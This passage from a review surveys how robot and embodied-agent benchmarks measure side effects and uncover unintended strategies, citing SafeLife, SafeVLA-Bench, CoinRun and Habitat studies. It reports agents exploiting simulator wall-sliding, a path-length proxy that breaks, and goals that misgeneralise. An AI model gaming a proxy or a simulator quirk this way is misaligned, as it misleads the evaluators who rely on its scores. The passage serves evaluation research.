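One disturbed cell can set off changes far away, many steps later, so a snapshot at the end of the episode isn't enough to measure side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore simulate each level with and without the agent's actions, and sample 1,000 further states from each version. The density of a square is the share of those states in which it holds a living green cell. The side-effect score is the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance between the two density maps. Moving one cell's worth of density by $x$ squares adds $\tanh(x/5)$ to the score, and density with no counterpart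 on the other map adds 1 per cell.

The same sum works for mugs on a counter divided into squares. Suppose that without the robot, two mugs stay at opposite ends of the counter. The robot slides one of them two squares along and knocks the other to the floor. Matching the two counters means moving one mug by two squares and adding the missing one:

$$\tanh(2/5) + 1 \approx 0.38 + 1 = 1.38.$$

Sliding the first mug ten squares would have added a penalty of 0.96, almost as much as losing it. Swapping the two mugs would have added no penalty, because a density doesn't record which mug is which.

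Agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained only to score points became 30–50% less disruptive early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, they became more efficient but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried penalising the agent for each cell that differed from its starting state. This failed in levels with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells, because it gave the agent an incentive to destroy the new cells. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports more success with a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In one level, the penalised agent left the green cells intact, while an unpenalised agent with the same start destroyed them.

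### Success without disturbance

Researchers working on simulated homes adopted simpler measures. *ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduced a task in which a one-armed robot picks up an object in a kitchen and carries it to a given point. The paper reports the usual success rate and a stricter one, which counts a success only if the robot did not hit or move anything else. With familiar kinds of object, the rates were 68.7% and 39.4%, so the robot disturbed something in about 43% of the successful episodes.

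In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) raised the success rate with unfamiliar objects from 62% to 82.7%, but the rate of success without disturbance rose only from 30% to 35.5%. In one of the paper's successful episodes, the agent moves a pot from the stove to the dining table, pushes a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter, and shoves the coffee maker across the kitchen.

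Ni and colleagues compare the objects' positions at the start and end of the episode, so bumping into a wall doesn't count, and neither does moving a bowl aside and putting it back. The simulator already tracks these positions, whereas contact forces take more computation. In a kitchen where nothing moves by itself, comparing with the starting state also gives the same result as comparing with the no-robot baseline. But the measure misses a hard blow that leaves an object where it was.

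They also tried reducing the reward by the total distance of all other objects from their starting places. Agents trained this way from scratch often learned to end the episode before reaching the goal, and succeeded only 18.0% of the time. Agents that received the penalty only after learning the task succeeded in 80.1% of episodes. They succeeded without disturbing anything in 46.5% of episodes, so 42% of their successes still involved a disturbance.

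A rule against moving anything else is less useful for tidying a room, where the task is to move things. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 100 household activities of this broader kind. Its efficiency measures include kinematic disarrangement, which tracks how much the agent moves things around, and it reports efficiency both in absolute terms and relative to human demonstrators. The 500 demonstrations, which people performed in virtual reality, provide a rough baseline for how a careful agent would behave. If a person clearing a table moved objects by 12 metres in total and a robot moved them by 18, the robot's figure would be 1.5 times the human one. That ratio doesn't distinguish between a robot that carried the same plates further and one that also moved a vase. People may also take less care in virtual reality, where nothing really breaks.

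### Eight kinds of clause

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks. It leaves the tasks unchanged and scores the recorded trajectories afterwards, so the ordinary success rates stay comparable with earlier ones. The rules, or clauses, fall into eight families. The table gives the share of episodes that broke each one where it applied. These figures pool 18 tabletop and nine kitchen policies and include failed episodes.

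| Clause | Limit | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | not scored | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | not scored | 1.0% |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Downward slip in the gripper | 2 cm | 0% | not scored |
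| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Robot hits itself | any contact | 1.9% | 3.6% |

A clause applies only if the simulator supplies the necessary signal and the task doesn't require the robot to break the clause. The tilt clause doesn't apply to putting a wine bottle in a rack, for example, because the robot has to tilt the bottle. Fixed rules turn tags for each task's mechanism and objects into a list of clauses, which is the same for every policy. Exemptions last for the whole episode, so a robot could carry the bottle upside down across the kitchen before racking it without breaking the tilt clause.

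Only the bystander clause directly measures side effects, and in the kitchen, robots broke it far less often than the tilt clause or the general limit on contact force. Most of the kitchen violations are better read as warning signs than as damage, because pressing on a cupboard with 210 newtons may leave no mark and a cup tilted by 16° may spill nothing.

### 201 newtons and 500 newtons

For each clause, the benchmark calculates a robustness margin, which is how far the episode stayed inside the limit at its worst moment. If $f_t$ is the contact force at time $t$, the margin for a 200-newton limit is

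$$\rho = \min_t\,(200 - f_t).$$

A peak force of 150 N gives a margin of 50, while 201 N gives −1 and 500 N gives −300. An episode is unsafe if any applicable clause has a negative margin. The unsafe-success rate is the share of all episodes that succeed but are unsafe, so contacts of 201 N and 500 N count the same.

The severity index separates them. It compares the size of the violation with the gap between the limit and an anchor, a value that marks a severe violation. For contact force the anchor is 400 N:

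$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{400-200}\right).$$

The 201 N contact has a severity of 1/200, or 0.005. The 500 N contact would have a severity of 300/200, or 1.5, but the formula caps severity at 1. Because of the cap, contacts of 400 N and 4,000 N get the same severity.

An episode takes the severity score of its worst clause, so hitting five things hard scores no worse than hitting one. The anchors for displacement, tilt and torque are set at twice their limits, so nudging a glass by 10 millimetres scores as severe as a 400 N blow. Fan and colleagues caution that equal scores do not imply equal harm.

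The index averages severity over all episodes, including failures. Of the nine kitchen policies, π0 had the lowest unsafe-success rate (12.3%) but the worst severity index (0.318). It succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes, which limited its unsafe successes, while its many failures still counted towards the index.

### How often successful robots broke a clause

Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, and these broke a clause in 18–28% of their episodes. In the kitchen, policies broke a clause in 38–56% of successful episodes. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the tabletop range also counts failed episodes. Across all the tabletop policies, an average of 19.6% of successful episodes included a broken clause.

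Two of the kitchen policies show why the denominator matters:

| Policy | Success rate | Unsafe-success rate | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 20.0% | 46% | 48% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 46% | 50% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has nearly twice the unsafe-success rate only because it succeeds nearly twice as often. The two robots are about equally likely to break a clause on a given attempt.

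Looking only at successful episodes also misses many violations. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed episodes broke a clause, compared with 22% of successful ones. Robots that did nothing had little effect on these results, since excluding episodes without contact changed the share of safe episodes by at most 3.8 percentage points.

The forces come from a simulator that smooths out brief impacts, so their exact sizes are not very reliable. In a small trial with a real arm, Fan and colleagues judged two of the clause families from video and found that four of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe (15%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%).

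### Do more capable robots do less damage?

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds hazards into its tasks. Its 66 simulated scenarios include hot cookware, fragile neighbouring objects and narrow gaps for passing things from hand to hand. An episode counts as unsafe if the robot exceeds a force limit, enters a heated zone, comes too close to an obstacle or a table edge, brings its two arms too close together, or does things in a dangerous order. The benchmark also monitors side effects, such as pushing an object that isn't part of the task too far.

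| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 12.5% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 25.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 29.4% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 37.5% |

For the policies that succeeded more often, smaller shares of both successes and failures were unsafe. Fan and colleagues found no such pattern in the kitchen. The five kitchen policies they tested from the same starting conditions had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%.

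The planted hazards may explain the difference. When a hot pan stands next to the target, a robot with poor aim is likely to miss the target and touch the pan, so better aim reduces both errors. Many of the kitchen violations, by contrast, are hard pushes, and a robot can learn to close drawers reliably without learning to close them gently. Four policies are too few to establish a general trend, although Lyu and colleagues report a similar pattern in a wider set of models.

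The benchmark sets a warning zone around each limit and records how long the robot spends there. In one episode, a robot successfully lifts a pot but spends about 62% of the time inside at least one warning or violation zone. It stays close to a heat source for about 40% of the episode without crossing the hard limit, which a yes-or-no rule for heat would have missed.

### A city that keeps moving

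*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) tested eight vision-language models, each steering an agent along the pavements and crossings of a simulated city. Other people and vehicles keep moving while the model chooses its next action. The agents reached their destinations in 94.4% of episodes, but in only 0.7% did so without any collision, contact with a trip, oil or water hazard, or traffic violation.

Most of the collisions happened while the model was thinking. On the most crowded routes, the agents had 40.7 collisions per episode, 34.3 of them between actions. When Xu and colleagues froze the city during the model's thinking time, collisions fell to 3.3 per episode and safe success rose to 19.8%. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the freeze may not account for the whole change. Longer reasoning slightly reduced collisions during movement, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode,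 but raised the total to 62.0.

How many of these collisions count as the agent's side effects depends on the baseline. All 40.7 count if the baseline is a street without the agent, where none of them would happen. But people would still bump into an agent left idle on the pavement, so many of the 34.3 would not count against that baseline. Xu and colleagues report the two kinds of collision separately, which avoids having to choose a baseline.

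The 0.7% is also too coarse to show most improvements. If safety events were independent and averaged five per episode, $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of episodes would have none. An agent with 40 events per episode could halve that number and still almost never complete an episode without any. The number of collisions is much more useful for judging whether an agent has improved.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

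| Benchmark | What makes a success unsafe | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| ManipulaTHOR | hitting or moving any other object | 43% |
| SafeVLA-Bench, tabletop | breaking any applicable clause | 19.6% on average |
| SafeVLA-Bench, kitchen | breaking any applicable clause | 38–56% |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | crossing a hard limit near a planted hazard | 12.5–37.5% |
| RT-Safe | any collision, hazard contact or traffic violation | 99% |

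OpenVLA-OFT appears in two of these benchmarks. Its successful runs were unsafe 18.5% of the time on the ordinary tabletop tasks and 12.5% of the time in the scenarios with planted hazards. These rates can't be compared directly because the benchmarks use different tasks and different criteria for unsafe behavior.

Episode length also matters, because one collision is enough to spoil an episode. A robot with a 99% chance of getting through any one minute safely has a 74% chance of getting through 30 such minutes. A city walk gives a robot many more chances to hit something than moving a bowl does.

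Even measures with similar names use different limits. *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) counts a bystander object as disturbed if it ends up more than 5 centimetres from where it started, whereas Fan and colleagues allow only 5 millimetres. In *Inhabitant*, Claude Opus 5.5 directed a simulated human body and completed 98.7% of 75 household tasks, with an average of 1.0 disturbed object and 9.3 collisions per episode. With the smaller limit, the number of disturbed objects would presumably have been higher. A fair comparison would require applying the same clauses to recordings of the same tasks.

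### Moving the limits

Fan and colleagues rescored their recordings under other limits. The table gives the average unsafe share of successes.

| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Displacement limit of 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit of 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| 500 N, 50 mm, 30° and double the torque | 2.4% | 19.0% |

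The headline rates therefore depend heavily on the force limit. The ranking of the policies is more stable, except for first place. With a limit of 500 N, the policy with the most safe episodes changed in all four tabletop suites and in the kitchen.

The right force limit isn't obvious. Fan and colleagues base their 200 N limit on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, cite the same document for a limit of 140 N. Neither limit was meant for stoves, which caused a problem in a *SPECOLA* task that involves turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 episodes but exceeded 140 N in 47 of them, each time while pressing the stove's button.

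The task requires the robot to press the button, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a rule that allows a brief push. The force must stay below 280 N and may exceed 140 N for no more than half a second. Only 12 of the 50 successes broke this rule, nine by pressing for too long and three with a sudden spike in force. Changing the rule reduced the share of successes counted as unsafe from 94% to 24%, although the robot's behaviour was the same.

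Fan and colleagues found similar cases. In a kitchen task where the robot moves an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of all nine policies broke a clause. Either the task requires the contact that broke the clause, or all nine policies make that contact unnecessarily. A few careful human demonstrations would help settle this by showing whether the task can be done within the limits.

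### Hazards nobody listed

Checking a run against a list of clauses can reveal only the hazards on that list. Fan and colleagues' list doesn't cover heat damage, actual spills or closeness to people. A robot could also leave the fridge open, or wipe the table with a dirty cloth, and still get a perfect score.

Comparing the whole scene with a baseline takes less foresight. SafeLife's score would register a change in any green pattern, and a household simulator could compare every object's position, temperature and cleanliness with a run in which the robot did nothing. This would catch the open fridge, but it would also list many trivial differences, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh a crumb against a broken glass. A before-and-after comparison also misses a hard blow that leaves no trace, which a force clause would catch. It makes sense to use both, and to have people look at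 the largest unexplained differences in successful runs.

Gaps in the list of clauses matter more when the clauses are used for training. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful episodes, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On one tabletop suite, its share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used new starting positions but the same clauses, so it doesn't show whether the robot also became gentler in ways the clauses don't cover. Wainwright and Eckersley advise against using SafeLife's side-effect score in training for this reason.

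### No violations in 60 episodes

Some side effects are on the list but too rare to turn up in a test. If a robot breaks something in a share $p$ of its episodes, the chance of seeing no breakages in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | Highest plausible true rate |
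|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 episodes in which nothing breaks, the true breakage rate could still be close to 5% per episode. A robot making ten trips a day at that rate would break something about every other day.

For the unsafe share of successes, $n$ is the number of successes, which may be much smaller than the number of episodes. In one of the tabletop suites, the policy OpenVLA-7B succeeded in 139 of 200 episodes and broke no clause in those 139. The true unsafe share of its successes could still be as high as 2.1%. It did break a clause in 29 of its 61 failures.

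The bound also assumes that the test episodes resemble those the robot will meet later. Sixty runs in a kitchen with nothing near the edge of the counter provide no evidence about how the robot would behave with a glass there. Running the same six layouts ten times each may provide little more information than running each one once, particularly if the policy behaves much the same way each time.

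## Experiments that expose unintended strategies

Recordings of a robot rarely reveal its strategy, because several strategies can produce the same recordings. Suppose a cup always stands at the left end of a kitchen counter, and a robot fetches it in all 100 episodes. The robot may have learned to reach for the cup, or to reach for the left end of the counter and close its gripper. Both strategies give the same visitation map, behaviour modes and success rate, so more episodes in the same kitchen wouldn't distinguish them.

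Moving the cup to the right end of the counter probably would. An evaluator can use recordings to guess at the strategy, then look for a change to the surroundings that would make a robot with that strategy behave differently from one with the intended strategy. It is best to change one feature at a time and to keep the policy frozen, because a robot that trains in the new kitchen may learn a new strategy there. The evaluator also needs to compare what the robot does, and not only whether it succeeds:

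| Behaviour after the cup moves to the right | Success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches right and picks up the cup | Yes | It was reaching for the cup |
| Reaches left and grasps air | No | It was reaching for a place |
| Reaches right and knocks the cup over | No | It was reaching for the cup, but grasps badly at this angle |

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided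 with the intended one during training.

The experimenters counted a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent missed the coin and still reached the end. If the agent died or got stuck on the way, they counted that as a capability failure.

The success rate alone would have misleadingly suggested that the agent was usually trying to get the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin often lies on the way. The follow-up suggests that the ordinary agent may have gained the extra 3.6 percentage points by avoiding monsters and lava. The 2021 experiments controlled well for this problem by estimating how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin had some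 effect on their behavior.

A little variety in training prevented the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Features that always occurred together in training are therefore good candidates for an evaluator to separate.

### Sliding along walls

In robotics, the simulator may make an unintended strategy possible. In Habitat, a widely used simulator for indoor navigation, a virtual robot that drives into a wall slides along it by default instead of stopping, which makes the robot pleasant for people to steer. If a robot touching a wall tries to move 25 centimetres into it at a 45° angle, it still moves about 18 centimetres along the wall.

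Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that trained agents exploited sliding in the Habitat simulator. An agent could press against an obstacle and slide round its corner in one step, whereas a real robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact. Habitat measured that step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through the obstacle, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible one. SPL, the score that combines success with path length, is capped at 1 for each episode, but a shortcut can still make up for a detour elsewhere on the route. In the terms of the earlier theory, the measured path length was a proxy that stopped matching the real path length when the agent touched a wall.

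Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three different layouts, and scanned each layout to make a replica in Habitat. They then ran nine frozen agents between the same points in the real room and the replicas, for a total of 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones. Across the agents, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

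They then searched for simulator settings that would better match the real results, trying sliding on and off at 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation to 0.844. For SPL, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked five of 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from nine. The best noise level was zero, the original setting, so turning off sliding accounts for the whole improvement.

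These correlations are uncertain because there were only nine agents. The 95% interval is roughly −0.55 to 0.75 for the first correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings using the same nine agents, so the true improvement may be smaller. Testing new agents in another building would be a better test of the settings.

A low correlation also doesn't establish that the agents had learned to exploit sliding. Sliding makes clumsy driving less harmful, so it could push every agent's success rate close to 100% even if none of them touched walls on purpose. Six of the nine agents had trained with sliding turned off and had no chance to learn to exploit it. In a larger set of scanned homes and offices, turning sliding off for the test reduced SPL by an average of 0.17 for these six agents and 0.27 for the three that had trained with sliding. Much of the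 loss therefore seems to come from the harder test conditions. At most, the extra 0.10 reflects a learned reliance on sliding, and even that is doubtful because the two groups had also trained with different amounts of movement noise.

The agents that had trained with sliding also did no worse in the real room, where their average SPL was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the other six. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot. That may be true of particular runs, but it doesn't show up in these averages.

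### Retrained agents and frozen agents

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied a different task in Habitat, in which the agent sees a photograph taken at its goal and has to stop within a metre of that place. They compared two designs. The first, based on an earlier agent called FGPrompt, is a small network that learns entirely by trial and error. The second, DEBiT, is larger, and its vision component is trained beforehand to compare pairs of images.

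| Training | Test | Small network: success | DEBiT: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| With sliding, then frozen | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then some without | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

The small network's success rates of 83.6% with sliding and 31.7% without it come from two agents trained separately. Disabling sliding for the first agent, without retraining it, reduced its success rate by 29 points to 54.6%. That is still 23 points higher than the rate for the second agent, which had never trained with sliding. The first agent is therefore unlikely to have depended entirely on sliding.

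Monaci and colleagues suggest that the small network learns less when trained without sliding because the agent keeps getting stuck, so it seldom reaches the goal and gets little practice at recognising it. The agents' failures fit this explanation. The one trained without sliding mostly stopped too early, in the wrong place, while the frozen one mostly ran out of time, often because it was stuck far from the goal. A separate test of the two vision networks also supports the explanation. The one trained with sliding placed the goal to within 2 metres and 20° in 41.6% of image pairs, compared with 31.9% for the other.

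It is easier for DEBiT than for the small network to separate the loss caused by relying on sliding from the loss caused by a harder task. The frozen DEBiT agent lost 31 points without sliding. An agent of the same design that trained without sliding reached 81.7%, only about 9 points below the original score, so the task remains quite feasible for this design. The other 22 points or so must come from habits that work only when the agent can slide along walls. Further training without sliding recovered 11 of the small network's 29 lost points, and the remaining 18 could come from either cause.

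### Six agents in slippery and sticky buildings

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that avoids the problem of retraining. They froze six published agents that follow written directions and ran each one twice through the same 1,839 episodes. The agents could slide along obstacles in one set of runs, while the simulator rejected any step into an obstacle in the other.

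They also wrote a guard, a small program that runs between the agent and the simulator and doesn't change the agent's network. It blocks a forward step if the same step has already failed or if the depth camera shows an obstacle too close. It then turns the agent towards open space, moves it one step and returns control to the agent.

| Agent | Successes with contact, sliding | Success, sliding | Success, blocked | Success, blocked, with guard |
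|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 41.7% | 64.6% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 40.2% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| OmniNav | 56.8% | 67.5% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| StreamVLN | 38.5% | 56.0% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| CMA | 40.9% | 30.2% | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Seq2Seq | 41.5% | 22.1% | 10.4% | not tested |

When agents could slide along obstacles, they touched an obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes. Preventing sliding reduced success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Both sets of runs used the same agents, so none of the drop comes from differences in training.

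Contact explains a good part of the fall in success. When Pham and colleagues blocked sliding, 44–91% of the successes with contact became failures, compared with 11–42% of those without contact. The second range is surprisingly high, because a run without contact never slides and so blocking shouldn't affect it. Presumably the agents or the software behave somewhat randomly from run to run, and running each agent twice with sliding allowed would measure how much. This randomness should have little effect on the overall fall, because it turns failures into successes as often as the reverse.

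The guard recovered 49–81% of the lost success. For four of the five agents, at least 93% of that gain came from episodes in which the agent had previously got stuck, and for StreamVLN the share was 79%. The agents could evidently find their way to many of these goals but lacked the skill of backing away from an obstacle, which sliding had made unnecessary.

This counts as an exploit only if the agents seek out walls, which the experiment doesn't test. They may just fail to avoid them. One could test agents trained with sliding and agents trained without it in the same building, with sliding enabled. If the agents trained with sliding touched walls more often, and especially at corners where contact shortens the route, that would be good evidence of an exploit.

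### Two definitions of a collision

The share of successes that involve contact depends heavily on how the evaluator detects contact. Pham and colleagues used a simulator flag that marks any step an obstacle cut short. Some navigation software instead infers a collision when the robot commands a forward step but hardly moves (less than a tenth of a millimetre in their version). If an obstacle turns a 25-centimetre step into an 18-centimetre slide, the flag records a collision but the movement test doesn't.

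The contact flag recorded contact in 41.7% of ETP-R1's successes, while the movement test detected it in 6.4%. Across the agents, the movement test missed 78–88% of the episodes with flagged contact when sliding was on. The test is reasonable for detecting a stuck robot but poor for counting collisions in a simulator that lets robots slide. Neither method measures force, so the results need the same caution as the unsafe-success rates in manipulation.

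Measuring contact only in successful episodes is misleading here too. When Pham and colleagues blocked sliding, StreamVLN's collisions rose from 6.8% to 41.4% of its steps. Yet the share of its successful episodes that involved contact fell from 38.5% to 17.6%, because most episodes with contact now ended in failure.

### Do robot arms repeat their demonstrations?

Similar doubts have arisen about vision-language-action models, many of which score above 90% on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks, and the objects start in almost the same positions, so a robot arm could do well by repeating a demonstrated motion.

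*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, by changing the objects, their positions, the instructions and the tasks. The models mostly failed when objects moved or tasks changed, with success often falling to zero. In one example, a model had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When a can of soup stood in the bottle's place, the model grasped the soup. When nothing was there, it grasped at the air. It also made nearly the same motion when the instruction was just "xxx". Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised sequences of actions.

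The results for changed tasks turned out to have a flaw. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, report that the benchmark's released code gave the model the original instruction while scoring it on the new task. A robot that did exactly as it was told would have failed. The same error meant that models never received the reworded instructions. It didn't affect the tests that moved objects. With the error corrected, π0.5 had the following success rates:

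| Group of tasks | Original | Reworded instruction | Changed appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

π0.5 copes well with most changes that leave the old motion valid and badly with changes that require a different one. An average over all the columns would hide this distinction.

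Chen and colleagues also examined what the robot did in 381 rollouts of π0.5 under a separate set of changes. One person watched each rollout and compared it with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the training data. The robot did something familiar in 69% of rollouts: the original task in 52%, another training task in 15%, and occasionally a mixture. In 27%, it did what the change required or came close, and in 4% its behaviour had no coherent pattern. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts, and the two agreed well on whether the behaviour was familiar (kappa 0.78).

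One test of π0.5 provides evidence against at least the simplest form of rote repetition. Researchers swapped two objects, so that the wrong one stood in the target's usual place, and then moved that object 10 centimetres. In all nine attempts, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position. A robot repeating a fixed motion would have closed its gripper on the empty spot. π0.5 seems to choose a familiar task and then use its cameras to carry it out. It doesn't simply ignore language either, since one set of changed instructions led it to perform a different training task in 21 of 30 rollouts.

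The same problem occurs on real robots. A robot arm's policy trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When the same number of demonstrations was spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40. As in CoinRun, variety in training kept the policy from associating the task with one place.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. The scene in most LIBERO tasks already indicates what to do, so a robot can ignore the instruction without doing worse. A second test gave stronger evidence of a problem. When the instruction named a different target object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

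Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose reduced success the most, with π0 falling from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6% respectively. These drops are weaker evidence about strategy. A new camera position alters the whole image, so a robot with the right strategy could fail because it no longer sees properly. Scores on this benchmark have improved a lot. Fei and colleagues reached 79.5% overall by training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. New viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult.

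### A full carton of milk

A robot can also succeed after a change without having adapted to it. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested this by making containers heavier. A milk carton, for example, went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and the instruction changed from "the milk" to "the full carton of milk". People lift heavier objects more slowly, so a robot that understood the instruction should probably do the same.

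Xu compared the ten commands that followed each grasp. Let $\bar d_{OX}$ be the average difference between a run with the original object and a run with the changed one, and let $\bar d_{OO}$ and $\bar d_{XX}$ be the average differences between two runs of the same kind. The measure is

$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{OO}+\bar d_{XX}\right)}.$$

If $R$ is close to 1, the change affected the robot's commands no more than running it again. The ratio isn't very sensitive. If every lift slowed by half the standard deviation between runs, $R$ would rise only to about 1.06.

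When the instruction mentioned a full container, five of the six models had vertical lift ratios between 0.99 and 1.05. One of the five, VLA-JEPA, lost less than 5 points of success because it gave much the same commands as before and these happened to be good enough. Its small loss therefore does not show that it handles heavy objects well.

The sixth model, SmolVLA, responded to the new wording of the instruction, not to the weight. It had a ratio of 1.38 and lifted more slowly, which would have looked like adaptation to the weight if Xu had not included two controls at the original weight. In those controls, the ratio was 1.35 when the instruction said "the empty carton of milk" and 1.40 when it said "the carton of milk", and the lift was slower both times.

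Xu also tried open containers with coffee or soup visible inside, using the same instruction. Two models, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, clearly changed how they lifted, but they lifted the heavier objects faster.

### Checking that a change is fair

A failure after a change is informative only if the robot could reasonably have succeeded. Chen and colleagues checked this with a simple program that knew where every object was. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts on one group of changed tasks, so the tasks were possible, but π0.5 succeeded in only 11% of its attempts. The program didn't have to recognise anything through a camera, so a person controlling the arm through the robot's own cameras would be a stricter check. The retrained DEBiT agent provides a similar check in the sliding experiments.

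Some of the more striking examples have no such check. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing, the instruction couldn't be carried out, and the models' training data presumably included no demonstrations of declining a task. The models grasped at the air, which suggests that their actions didn't depend on whether the bottle was there, but it isn't clear what a well-behaved policy with the same training would have done instead.

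### Strategies that survive the test

Like lists of safety clauses, these experiments detect only what somebody thinks to test for. Kadian and colleagues discovered wall-sliding because they wanted to know why simulated and real results disagreed so badly. An unexplained discrepancy like this is often a better guide to what to change than a list of standard perturbations. Even a known exploit can go unnoticed if papers don't report the setting that allows it. Monaci and colleagues checked the code of six navigation projects and found sliding turned off in five and left on in the sixth, FGPrompt. Pham and colleagues surveyed papers on following directions and found only three that stated which setting they used.

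Changing one feature at a time can also miss a strategy that relies on either of two cues. Suppose a robot finds a cup either by its usual place on the counter or by the red mat under it. If the evaluator moves the cup and mat together, the robot follows the mat. If the evaluator replaces the mat but leaves the cup in place, the robot goes to the usual place. It passes both tests, but it would fail if the evaluator moved the cup and replaced the mat in the same test. Testing pairs of changes would reveal this, but with 20 features there are 190 pairs to test.

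Training a model on the kinds of change in a test may teach it to handle only those kinds. Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 extra demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. When an instruction named a new destination for a bowl, the robot put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 rollouts before this training and in 3 of 30 afterwards. But when the instruction named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl, which had appeared in every instruction for that group of tasks.

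## Records from deployed robots and vehicles

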